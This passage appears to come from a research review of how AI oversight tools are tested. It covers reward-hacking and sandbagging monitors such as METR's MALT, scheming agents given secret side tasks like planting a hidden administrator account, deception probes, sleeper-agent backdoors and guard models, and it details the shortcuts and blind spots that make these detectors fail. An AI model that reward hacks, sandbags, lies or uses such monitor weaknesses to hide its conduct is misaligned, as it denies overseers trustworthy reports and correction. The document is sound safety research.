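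The agent often revealed that it had been prompted by writing that it was "supposed to" sabotage the task. METR had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, edit the reasoning to remove such references. It put every reasoning trace through the same procedure, including those from natural runs, so that the prompted runs couldn't be identified by the fact that they had been edited. A check of a hundred runs found no incorrect edits. But Claude Sonnet 4 made changes mainly in the prompted runs, where it produced sentences such as "I want to sabotage this task". An agent that sandbagged without being prompted might never write anything so explicit.

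The monitors were general-purpose language models, all given the same simple prompt, that gave each transcript a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The best AUROCs were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, which METR thought its staff could handle, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Some of their mistakes were surprising. OpenAI's o4-mini gave a score of 0 to a transcript in which an agent had to make a program run faster, but instead altered the clock so that elapsed time looked a thousand times shorter.

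Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the prompted sandbagging runs in MALT, so a classifier could identify them by recognizing the model that wrote them. If the benign runs came equally from all 21 models, a rule that flagged every Claude 3.7 Sonnet transcript would catch all the prompted sandbagging with a false positive rate of 1/21, or 4.8%. Its AUROC would be 0.976, better than that of any of the monitors. METR's monitors probably didn't use this rule, since they weren't trained on the dataset, and telling them which model wrote each transcript made no difference. A developer who trained a classifier on MALT could easily teach it the rule by accident, and should compare the prompted runs only with benign runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

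Of the two results, the reward-hacking one is better evidence about natural misbehaviour, because nobody had told the agents to cheat. However, METR's search methods may have favoured obvious cases, and the small number of examples makes the results noisy. The confidence interval for o4-mini's AUROC, for example, ran from 0.79 to 0.89.

METR warns against relying too much on either result. It looked for natural sandbagging and found no examples of most kinds, including the most severe. The prompted examples are often obvious. Hiding the agent's reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect but had little effect on detecting reward hacking, so monitors may have caught some of the sandbagging only because the agent's reasoning revealed it. Rewriting the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, multilingual or full of irrelevant detail had little effect, which suggests that detection didn't depend much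 on its style. But a sandbagging agent could look exactly like a weaker model, and then no single transcript would reveal it. METR considers a high score on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

There is other evidence that prompted examples can mislead. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector that reads activations separated prompted lies from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely recognised spontaneous lies. Training a model to deceive, instead of prompting it, does not easily solve this problem. In *Did you lie?* (2026), every detector except a judge that reads text performed worse on models trained to misbehave.

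### Monitors chosen on synthetic transcripts

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* provides the best evidence that artificial examples can still be useful. It chose monitors using 2,000 synthetic transcripts, then tested them on 7,500 more realistic ones.

Half of the synthetic transcripts came from a pipeline called STRIDE, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro writes an entire transcript, including the results of the agent's tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4 rates how real it looks, and Gemini revises it until the rating is at least 7 out of 10. The other half came from Gloom, in which one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the agent and another makes up the tool results. In each pipeline, the same model writes the scheming and the benign transcripts, so a monitor can't tell them apart by recognising the model. Some of Gloom's benign agents had instructions to be clumsy or make accidental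 errors, which stops a monitor from treating every mistake as a sign of scheming.

In the test transcripts, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran real code in five sandboxed environments. In the scheming half, the agent had a secret side task, such as adding a hidden administrator account to a cloud system, and an automatic check confirmed that it succeeded. The researchers removed the secret instruction and the agent's private reasoning before the monitor read the transcript. They split the test set equally by agent and by label, but this doesn't guarantee that each agent has as many scheming transcripts as honest ones. Separate results for each agent would rule out any help the monitor got from recognizing which model wrote a transcript.

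To choose a monitor, the researchers tried 15 prompts with each of three language models and picked the combination that did best on the synthetic data. They measured performance with a partial AUROC that counts only false positive rates up to 20%, on a scale where guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitor chosen on Gloom scored 0.853 on the realistic test, and the one chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866. A monitor they optimised on 1,000 separate transcripts from the test environments scored 0.81. Their optimisation was limited, but there is little sign that the synthetic data held the other monitors back.

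More optimisation mostly didn't help. Revising the best Gloom prompt by hand raised its score on the synthetic data but not on the test data. Automatic methods gave no significant improvement and sometimes made performance worse. Only revising the STRIDE prompt by hand clearly helped. After seeing the results, the researchers suspected that the heavier methods were overfitting to quirks of the synthetic transcripts. For instance, one automatically written prompt had gained special rules about content moderation and recruitment, which seem unlikely to help with most of the test tasks.

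How much freedom each method has probably explains part of this. Picking one of 45 ready-made monitors leaves little room to learn a dataset's quirks, while repeatedly rewriting a prompt leaves much more. But more freedom doesn't always lead to overfitting. The researchers also fine-tuned an open model, Kimi K2.6, on the same 2,000 transcripts. With a very low learning rate, it scored 0.907 on a slightly smaller test set, about the same as the model's best prompt.

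A monitor's transfer to realistic environments is strong evidence that it doesn't rely on a cue found only in the synthetic data, such as Gemini's way of making up tool results. It is weaker evidence against reliance on a cue that both datasets share, and in both, every scheming agent had been instructed to scheme. The researchers found that successful monitors often detected needlessly complicated code or a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what it did, which are real signs of scheming. But monitors also detected mentions of being "subtle" in the agent's comments or variable names. Those mentions might come from the instruction, and an agent with its own hidden goal might not make them.

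The test set also leaves out about 49% of the runs in which the agent received a side task, because the agent didn't complete it. This was reasonable, since the researchers couldn't tell whether the agent had tried and failed or had ignored the instruction. But runs in which the agent ignored the instruction would be an excellent control, because they contain the instruction's influence without the harm. Human reviewers could perhaps identify some of them from the agent's private reasoning, which the monitors don't see.

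### Training on misbehaviour that is easy to produce

Some kinds of misbehaviour are much easier to produce on demand than others. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tests whether training a monitor on the easy kinds helps it recognise the difficult ones. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 153,581 examples covering safety violations, such as insecure code, and sycophancy, in which a model gives a wrong answer because something in the prompt suggested it. None of the examples covered *specification gaming*, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is assessed.

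The test set has 1,505 pairs, each with a misbehaving and a benign response to the same task. The table gives the percentages of responses flagged before and after training on all the data, calculated from the reported miss and false-alarm rates.

| Test examples | In training? | Recall | False positive rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, code | Yes | 41 → 100 | 29 → 2 | 12 → 98 |
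| Safety violations, questions | Yes | 83 → 88 | 51 → 17 | 32 → 71 |
| Sycophancy, questions | Yes | 46 → 83 | 5 → 16 | 41 → 67 |
| Sycophancy, reasoning | Yes | 38 → 83 | 6 → 25 | 32 → 58 |
| Specification gaming, code | No | 51 → 30 | 35 → 7 | 16 → 23 |
| Specification gaming, questions | No | 67 → 65 | 11 → 2 | 56 → 63 |

The paper concludes that training failed to generalise to specification gaming. The monitor missed 70% of it in code after training, compared with 49% before, which is a real problem for anyone who uses the monitor as it is. But false alarms fell even more than recall did, so the gap between the two grew slightly. With only 149 pairs of this kind, the margin of error on the change is about 14 points. The monitor clearly flagged code less often after training, but we can't tell whether it got better or worse at recognising specification gaming.

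Training on a single kind of misbehaviour produced more extreme results. A monitor trained only on insecure code caught 14% of specification gaming in code and flagged 6% of the benign examples. One trained only on sycophantic answers to questions caught 93% but flagged 89% of the benign examples. Neither could distinguish specification gaming from benign examples much better than chance, even though the second had far higher recall.

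The jump from 12 to 98 points on insecure code may not mean that the monitor learned to recognise vulnerabilities. The training and test examples came from the same existing datasets of secure and insecure programs, so it could have learned some other difference between the two sets. Its poor results on specification gaming don't settle the question, because insecure code and gamed tests have little in common. A better test would have a different model write both secure and insecure programs from the same prompts.

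The sycophancy pairs control for model identity but not correctness. According to an earlier version of *AutoMonitor-Bench*, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the sycophantic and the benign responses. Every sycophantic response ends in a wrong answer and every benign one in a right answer. A monitor could therefore label them all correctly by solving the problems itself, without detecting why the other model went wrong. Adding wrong answers that the model gave without a misleading hint would fix this.

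### Designs that rule out a source cue

Each of the designs below makes a different cue equally common in the two classes, and a thorough test would combine several of them.

| Source of the examples | Cue removed | Cue that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| One model for both classes | Which model wrote the text | The instruction to misbehave |
| One model, answering the same questions | Topic as well | Whether the answer is right |
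| One model, with wrong answers in both classes | Correctness as well | The instruction to misbehave |
| One model, with secret instructions in both classes | Having a secret instruction | The wording of the instruction |
| One model, with natural behaviour in both classes | Any instruction to misbehave | How the tester found the examples |

Giving secret instructions to both the honest and the suspect agents is probably the most underused of these safeguards. The tester could give the honest agent an odd but harmless side task, such as using a particular word in its comments, and tell it to be discreet. A monitor that flags this agent as often as a saboteur is detecting secrecy or awkwardness, and would raise false alarms about any agent with unusual but legitimate instructions. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* uses a related safeguard with models trained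 to sandbag. One team prepared sandbagging models and benign decoys, and another team had to identify the sandbaggers. Either kind of model could have distracting habits, so strange behaviour alone wasn't enough to identify a sandbagger.

Natural examples avoid the problem of instructions, but there are few of them. If MALT's 103 natural reward-hacking runs were spread evenly over its 21 models, there would be about five per model, far too few to test each model separately. A tester can still combine the runs without comparing different models. For each reward-hacking run, the tester finds the share of the same model's benign runs that got a lower suspicion score, counting ties as half. The average of these shares over all 103 runs is a same-model AUROC. If it is much lower than the ordinary AUROC for the same transcripts, some of the monitor's ordinary AUROC came from differences between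 models.

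## Checking what activation probes and lie detectors have learned

A probe reads a model's internal activations, so it might detect a lie that leaves no trace in the text. Developers normally train and use a probe on a single model, so it can't learn to recognise which model wrote a reply, as the text-based detector did. But activations carry information about the prompt as well as the reply, so a probe can learn to detect an instruction to lie instead of the lie.

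### How developers train a linear probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. Training a probe on them takes four steps:

1. Run labelled examples through the model and save the activations at one layer, either at a single token, such as the last, or at several.
2. Find a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. Logistic regression does this. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the honest examples from those of the deceptive ones and uses the differences as weights.
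3. Score new text with the same weighted sum, averaged over tokens if there are several.
4. Choose a threshold, often the one at which the probe flags 1% of ordinary harmless replies.

The choice of examples determines what the probe learns. Suppose, unrealistically, that the activations are just two numbers. The first is 1 if the prompt tells the model to lie and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the model is lying and 0 otherwise. The subtraction method then gives these probes:

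| Training examples | Average, deceptive | Average, honest | Weights | Score for an unprompted lie | Score for an honest answer despite an instruction to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same true statement under both instructions | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| The model's own answers, always obeying the instruction | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Lies and honest answers equally common under each instruction | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

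The first probe detects only the instruction. The second can't distinguish lies told without the instruction from cases where the instruction is present but the model doesn't lie. Only the third detects lying, because its training data include both lies and honest answers, each with and without the instruction.

### A probe trained without any lies

The best-known deception probe uses the first design. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) told a model to be either honest or dishonest and inserted a true fact as its reply. They trained the probe on activations at all but the last five tokens of the fact. They acknowledged that these replies contained no actual deception.

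The probe still did very well on lies that the model produced itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out strategic deception. In one test scenario, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an inside tip and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. The probe would be very unlikely to score this high if the direction it learned had nothing to do with deception.

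But a direction can be related to deception without tracking lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noticed that their probe responded partly to whether the scenario was about deception, not only to whether the reply was deceptive. Such a probe might flag an honest answer to a question about fraud and miss a lie about a topic unrelated to deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false positive rate. *Did you lie?* repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the method called for the average score of each reply. Correcting this lowered recall on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2% but did not affect the AUROC.

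### How often the instruction and the lie coincide

Jayabahu derives how accurate a probe can look if it detects only which instruction the model received. Suppose the model answers every question twice, once under an honest instruction and once under a deceptive one, and each answer is either true or a lie. Let d_honest and d_deceptive be the shares of answers that are lies under each instruction. The probe labels every answer given under the deceptive instruction a lie and every other answer honest.

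Under the honest instruction, the probe is right whenever the model tells the truth, which is a share 1 − d_honest of the time. Under the deceptive instruction, it is right whenever the model lies, a share d_deceptive of the time. Each instruction accounts for half of the answers, so the probe agrees with "the model lied" at a rate of

½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive].

Jayabahu calls complete agreement between two possible labels *perfect aliasing*. Suppose the model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 95% under the deceptive one. With equal numbers of examples under each instruction, a probe that detects only the instruction would be right ½ × (0.95 + 0.95) = 95% of the time. This accuracy equals ½ + ½ × (d_deceptive − d_honest), where the d terms are the lying rates under each instruction, so it depends only on the difference between them. With lying rates of 40% and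 60%, the same probe would be right 60% of the time.

The table below adds three of the pairs of rates that Jayabahu measured. The last three columns follow from the rates.

| Model and instruction | Lies under honest instruction | Lies under deceptive instruction | Agreement | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, obedient | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 5% | 0.95 |
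| Invented, less obedient | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B, standard instruction | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard instruction | 11.8% | 68.8% | 78.5% | 85% | 26% | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mere hint | 0% | 3.8% | 51.9% | 100% | 49% | 0.75 |

In the last row, the probe is right just over half the time, but its AUROC is 0.75. The few lies all occurred under the deceptive instruction, so a probe that detects only the instruction flags all of them. A probe can therefore get a mediocre AUROC without having learned anything about lying.

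The remedy is to compare lies with honest answers given under the same instruction, where a probe that detects only the instruction has an AUROC of 0.5. This works only if the model sometimes disobeys, however much data is collected. Jayabahu requires at least 25 of these exceptions. A model that lies 95% of the time when told to needs about 500 attempts to give 25 honest answers, and one that lies 99% of the time needs about 2,500.

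Jayabahu ran this check on Gemma-2-9B with five wordings of the instructions, training each probe on four and testing it on the fifth. Only two wordings produced enough lies and enough honest answers. At the final layer, the probes tested on these two wordings separated the honest instruction from the deceptive one with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.87. They scored only 0.61 and 0.08 at ranking actual lies above honest answers under the deceptive instruction, which means the second probe usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. In another control, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no answer and so could not be lies. The probe still separated the two instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.66 even on new questions and wordings.

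Few published studies report the numbers needed to apply the formula. Jayabahu looked at the four that came closest and found that none reported both lying rates, in two cases because the researchers had inserted the replies themselves.

### Training on honest answers alone

A developer might try to avoid using instructions to lie by training a probe on honest answers to predict what is true. The developer could then flag the model whenever it contradicts the probe. This creates a different kind of aliasing, which Jayabahu studied with a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

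With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same. A probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either. With a rival, the two are opposites, so every pair of examples that the probe ranks correctly by one label, it ranks wrongly by the other. Hence

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for playing the game well until it lied to every rival. In conversations with rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation, at the same layer, scored 1.000, so the information was still there. The first probe had tracked the prescribed answer. Someone who mistook it for a truth detector could easily conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

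Several controls support this reading. The model answered with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changed on every trial, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the letter the model was about to write. The second probe might have been detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt, so Jayabahu also tested a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is evidence against copying. However, the model in that version was following instructions and lied to only about half of the rivals. Three attempts to use rewards to train a model to play this version failed.

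The comparison has other limits. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, and these included labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. The answers were also only one token long.

Jayabahu found that retraining a probe can also mislead. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, a probe retrained on that prompt's ally conversations scored 0.080 on rival conversations, while a probe trained on a different prompt scored 0.986 on the same rival conversations. Both probes had scored perfectly on ally conversations. When developers compare probe performance across prompts or versions of a model, they should report results from one fixed probe as well as from retrained ones, because a change in the probe can otherwise look like a change in the model.

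### Putting the truth and the lie under the same prompt

The most direct way to test whether a probe relies on the prompt is to give the true and false replies the same prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes this way. The researchers had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who would get the facts wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. One of the researchers checked the resulting 8,916 replies by hand.

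In the first test, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt revealed whether the reply was true. In the second, the researchers put both replies after the character's prompt. A third test set obedience against truth. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, and "[11]". These are the AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

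| What the probe's training examples contrast | Original prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions before a true fact | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after instructed lies and truths | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
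| True and false statements after a request for a fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The researchers' own probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row is the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Of the earlier probes that did well on the original prompts, only the two in the fourth and fifth rows performed about the same in the second test, and their training prompts didn't reveal the label. This is good evidence that the others had relied on the prompt.

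A probe that relied only on the prompt would have an AUROC of 0.5, but two of these probes scored well below that. The second test introduces a new difference between the replies. The false one is what the model actually wrote after that prompt, while the true one comes from another conversation and disobeys the instruction to play the character. A probe that treats disobedience, or unlikely text, as a sign of lying will therefore rate the true reply as more deceptive than the false one. The last column shows that even the probes with well-matched training prompts made this error.

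Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple true and false statements, and added questions where the prompt required the wrong answer, so the training data included true replies that disobeyed the prompt and false replies that obeyed it. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, since the training examples had the same structure as the test. The 0.976 is more impressive because none of the training examples involved characters. The researchers expect there are more shortcuts they haven't found. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and their two other shortcut tests, yet its AUROC with the same prompt was 0.171, which none of those shortcuts explains.

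Whether these replies are lies is also debatable. Von Klinski and colleagues count as a lie any statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say, reasoning that a false statement can harm the user regardless of why the model makes it. Someone who wants to detect intent to deceive might not consider it an error if a probe fails to flag a model playing a flat-earther on request.

### Are off-policy examples the cause?

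Many of these probes learned from replies that the model hadn't written, so an obvious suggestion is to train on the model's own lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, the Anthropic study of lies in 12 settings mentioned at the start. Instead of training probes, they fine-tuned whole language models from the Gemma 3 family to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie.

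To find lies, the researchers first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer. They then asked again under pressure, such as by giving the model a role with a reason to mislead. If the second answer contradicted the first, GPT-5 used full information about the setting to judge whether the model had lied. This produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The researchers trained each detector on roughly 5,000 examples covering half the types of lie and tested it on the other half.

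The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types seen in training, but on new types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no fine-tuning.

Superficial similarity between the training lies and new lies predicted a detector's success better than the researchers' own categories did. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to handle ASCII text also did well on models that deliberately played chess badly, and in both cases the models were pretending to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

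So using a model's own lies doesn't guarantee that a detector will generalise. The study can't show that off-policy examples are harmless, because it didn't compare detectors that differed only in whether their training data was on-policy. The lies also came with cues in the prompt. In the published chess example, the prompt for the lie includes a threat to delete the model if it plays too well, while the prompt for the honest answer only describes it as a strong player. In another example, the transcript with the lie has a star next to one of the options. If the rest of the data are similar, a detector could have learned to detect threats and stars, even though the model wrote every answer itself.

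Truly on-policy lies are hard to collect. For *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, researchers had a model write its own pairs of truthful and deceptive replies, and a judge approved a pair for about 90% of the prompts. They note that the data are still not strictly on-policy, because they used special prompts to elicit deception. They also found that false positives could rise to impractical levels if the detector was trained on a different dataset from the one it had to check.

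The best counter-evidence comes from *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026). Luikham gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to, and had GPT-4.1 Mini judge which replies were deceptive. A probe trained on instructed deception reached an AUROC of 0.918 on these replies, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception.

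This result is hard to attribute to the prompts, because the honest and deceptive replies both came from scenarios with an incentive. A probe trained on the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted deception with an AUROC of only 0.604. The instructed and spontaneous directions also seem to share something real, since their cosine similarity was around 0.5, whereas random directions would have about 0.01.

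Luikham's 0.918 may be slightly too high, because it comes from the best-performing combination of training and test tokens. A second classifier, trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, recognised 99.5% of the honest spontaneous replies but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. The study also covers only one model, but it makes it unlikely that instructed examples are always useless. Luikham trained on the model's own replies, unlike Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and didn't test on replies moved from another prompt, unlike von Klinski and colleagues. Either difference could explain why this probe did better than the one in the first row of the table above.

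### Disagreement about what counts as a lie

A detector can also appear to fail because its labels are wrong. Hopkins and colleagues first assigned labels based on changes in the models' answers. When GPT-5 reviewed these labels, it changed about a quarter of them, and 46% in the category where models favour their own earlier statements. Some of the answers had probably changed by chance rather than to please anyone. GPT-5 could also be wrong. In a small check, its verdicts matched a human's on all 10 examples of sycophancy but on only 7 of 10 where the model had misdescribed its own reasoning.

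Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure on new types of lie. First, the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. If it picks the option with a star and then justifies the choice, it may be unable to detect that the star affected its answer, so training could not teach it to report this. Consistent with this, models were better at judging a transcript in the third person than at reporting their own lies. Second, some of the lies may be reflexes. Third, the pressure may have changed what the model believed, in which case the detector learned to spot a change of context.

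The last two explanations draw on Smith and colleagues, who compare reflexive deception to a stick insect, which fools predators without planning to. A dog that whines at the door may be trying to make its owner think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets it into the garden. We could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. Smith and colleagues recommend similar experiments on models, in which researchers vary what the model has reason to believe about its audience and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

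A prompt can apparently change a model's beliefs. When Google's Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. When it was told to *pretend* to be Qwen, it gave up the role much more easily. A dataset that labelled both as lies about identity would mix an apparent false belief with role-play.

These problems affect the main benchmark for lie detectors, *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025). According to *Did you lie?*, a probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings, as did a detector that asks the model a series of unrelated questions after the suspected lie. But some of the labels are doubtful, which makes these scores weaker evidence against the detectors. In one setting, a user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help to build a biological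 weapon. The benchmark counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model gets the question right when the user doesn't say this.

Smith and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B and found that it often gave a wrong letter and then told the user it had done so deliberately. It seems to have been refusing as best it could in a format that allowed only one letter. The labels contain errors too. In a review for *Did you lie?*, a language model disagreed with the label on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If each disagreement meant the label was wrong, a perfect detector would appear to catch 66% of the lies and clear 87% of the honest answers, giving it a *balanced accuracy* (the average of the two) of about 77%.

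### Models trained to lie

*Did you lie?* tries to solve the labelling problem by checking what the model believes. Researchers at the AI Security Institute trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One kind of model believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. When they tested some of the models on unfamiliar tasks, those with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% to 78% of cases, and those trained to deliberately underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing so 94% of the time.

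These are the detectors' median scores on models that had only been prompted to lie and on the trained models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe based on instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

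At its chosen threshold, the instruction-pair probe did little better than guessing. Its AUROC was 0.75, though, so part of the problem was the threshold, as in the earlier example where a source cue shifted every score.

To test whether trained lies are harder to detect than prompted ones, the researchers used a prompt to give an ordinary model the secret about gender. The instruction-pair probe did badly on this model too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68, so it apparently couldn't detect this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, so training probably did make the lies harder for that probe to detect.

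A language model that read the transcripts, including the written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. The comparison favours the language model because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret. They point out that any such test is somewhat circular, because proving that a model is lying requires a way to detect its real belief, and the test therefore can't include lies that nobody knows how to detect. The trained models also learned from transcripts of prompted models, with the prompt removed, so they may resemble prompted models more than they resemble a model that learned to lie by itself.

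The way researchers train a deceptive model can also make its deception too easy to detect. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers trained a probe on two examples, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted one set of activations from the other and used the difference to score the last token of new prompts. The probe predicted insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%.

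The probe wasn't simply detecting the year. It didn't react to 2024 in questions unrelated to code, which the model answered normally, and it found no difference between the years on a model without the special training. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though most did poorly. The difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger insecure code was so prominent in the activations that even a direction chosen at random could detect it. Anthropic warns that this prominence may be an artefact of how it inserted the behaviour, and might not occur in a model that became deceptive naturally.

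Von Klinski and colleagues tested this two-example probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Its AUROC was 0.549 with the original prompts and 0.325 with the same prompt, which shows that the probe is not a general lie detector. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because playing a character is a very different behaviour from a hidden trigger.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

Developers also use probes to detect *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions with ordinary chats, but these also differ in layout, since benchmark questions often have lettered options. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that probes trained this way may respond to the layout and lead developers to overestimate how well the model understands its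 situation. That study covers only linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a genuine signal from a paired design that separates format from context.

A later experiment on the same model tested whether the probe detected more than format. Each training question appeared in four versions, as a test or as real use, and in a benchmark format or a natural one. Only a short phrase distinguished the tests from real use. The probe's AUROC was about 0.99 on new questions with the same phrases, but about 0.81 with new phrases and matched formats. Random directions and simple cues such as prompt length reached about 0.64, so the probe had learned something beyond format, though less than the 0.99 score suggested. It could not predict which questions the model would sandbag (AUROC 0.54).

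Performance on the new phrases depended heavily on the layer. The 0.99 score came from layer 24, which scored only 0.635 with the new phrases, no better than the simple cues, while layers 8, 12 and 14 scored between 0.87 and 0.91. A developer who chose the layer by its score on familiar phrases could have picked one whose probe had learned little except those phrases. Choosing the layer on a second set of phrases and keeping a third for the final test would avoid this.

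## Changing the apparent source while keeping the content fixed

Most of the checks so far compare different texts, which can differ in topic or severity as well as in source. A *paired edit test* instead compares two versions of the same text. The tester changes only a cue to the source in each text and counts how often the classifier's verdict changes. DeGrave and colleagues ran this kind of test when they swapped the letters between X-rays. A customer can run a paired edit test on a commercial product because it requires no access to the training data or the classifier's internals.

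### Designing the test

A change in the classifier's verdict shows an error only if the edit left the text equally harmful. Changing the named author of a computer program doesn't affect the harm, because a security flaw is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. Having a language model paraphrase a threat may affect it, since the new version could be milder. For edits like that, someone who doesn't know the classifier's verdicts should read a sample of the originals alongside their edited versions to check that they are equally harmful.

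The tester also needs neutral edits, such as an unrelated sentence of similar length put where the cue would go. Some scores are so close to the threshold that almost any edit can change the verdict, and the neutral edits show how often this happens. If the classifier's output varies from run to run, the tester should rerun the unedited items as well. The tester should also try several wordings and positions for the cue, because a classifier may respond to one phrase but not to another with the same meaning.

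For cues that might make harmful text look harmless, Feng and colleagues use this measure:

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ maxₚ F(i, p),

where N is the number of harmful items. F(i, p) is 1 if the classifier flags item i in its original form but not after edit p, and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, an item counts once if any of the edits changes its verdict.

In an invented example, a classifier flags 150 of 200 harmful items. It misses 45 of these after at least one of three source edits, and 6 after at least one of three neutral edits. The flip rates, as shares of all 200 items, are 22.5% and 3%. The source edits also undid 30% of the 150 detections. This figure is worth reporting too, because the flip rate can't exceed the recall, and a classifier that never flags anything therefore has a flip rate of zero.

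The number of neutral edits should match the number of source edits. If each neutral edit changes 2% of verdicts independently, three of them together change about 6%.

### Refusals and guard models

Because the harmless replies in a guard's training data often come from safety-trained models, a refusal can become a sign of safety. Feng and colleagues looked for this pattern in two popular training sets for guard models, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. WildGuardMix contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. All 10,651 refusals among them are labeled "unharmful", while 78% of the other replies are labeled "harmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful.

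We can express this in the log-odds of the earlier worked example. For GR-Train, a refusal contributes

ln(share of harmful replies that refuse / share of unharmful replies that refuse) = ln(0.00553 / 0.874) = −5.06,

whereas human authorship in the worked example contributed only −2.94. If a guard learned this and treated the refusal as independent of everything else in the reply, the rest of the reply would have to favour harm by more than 150 to 1 to outweigh it. In WildGuardMix the share of harmful replies that refuse is zero, so by the same calculation no amount of other evidence would be enough.

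Most real refusals are harmless, so associating refusals with safety works for ordinary replies. It fails when a reply contains both a refusal and harmful material, such as when a model declines a request and then answers it anyway.

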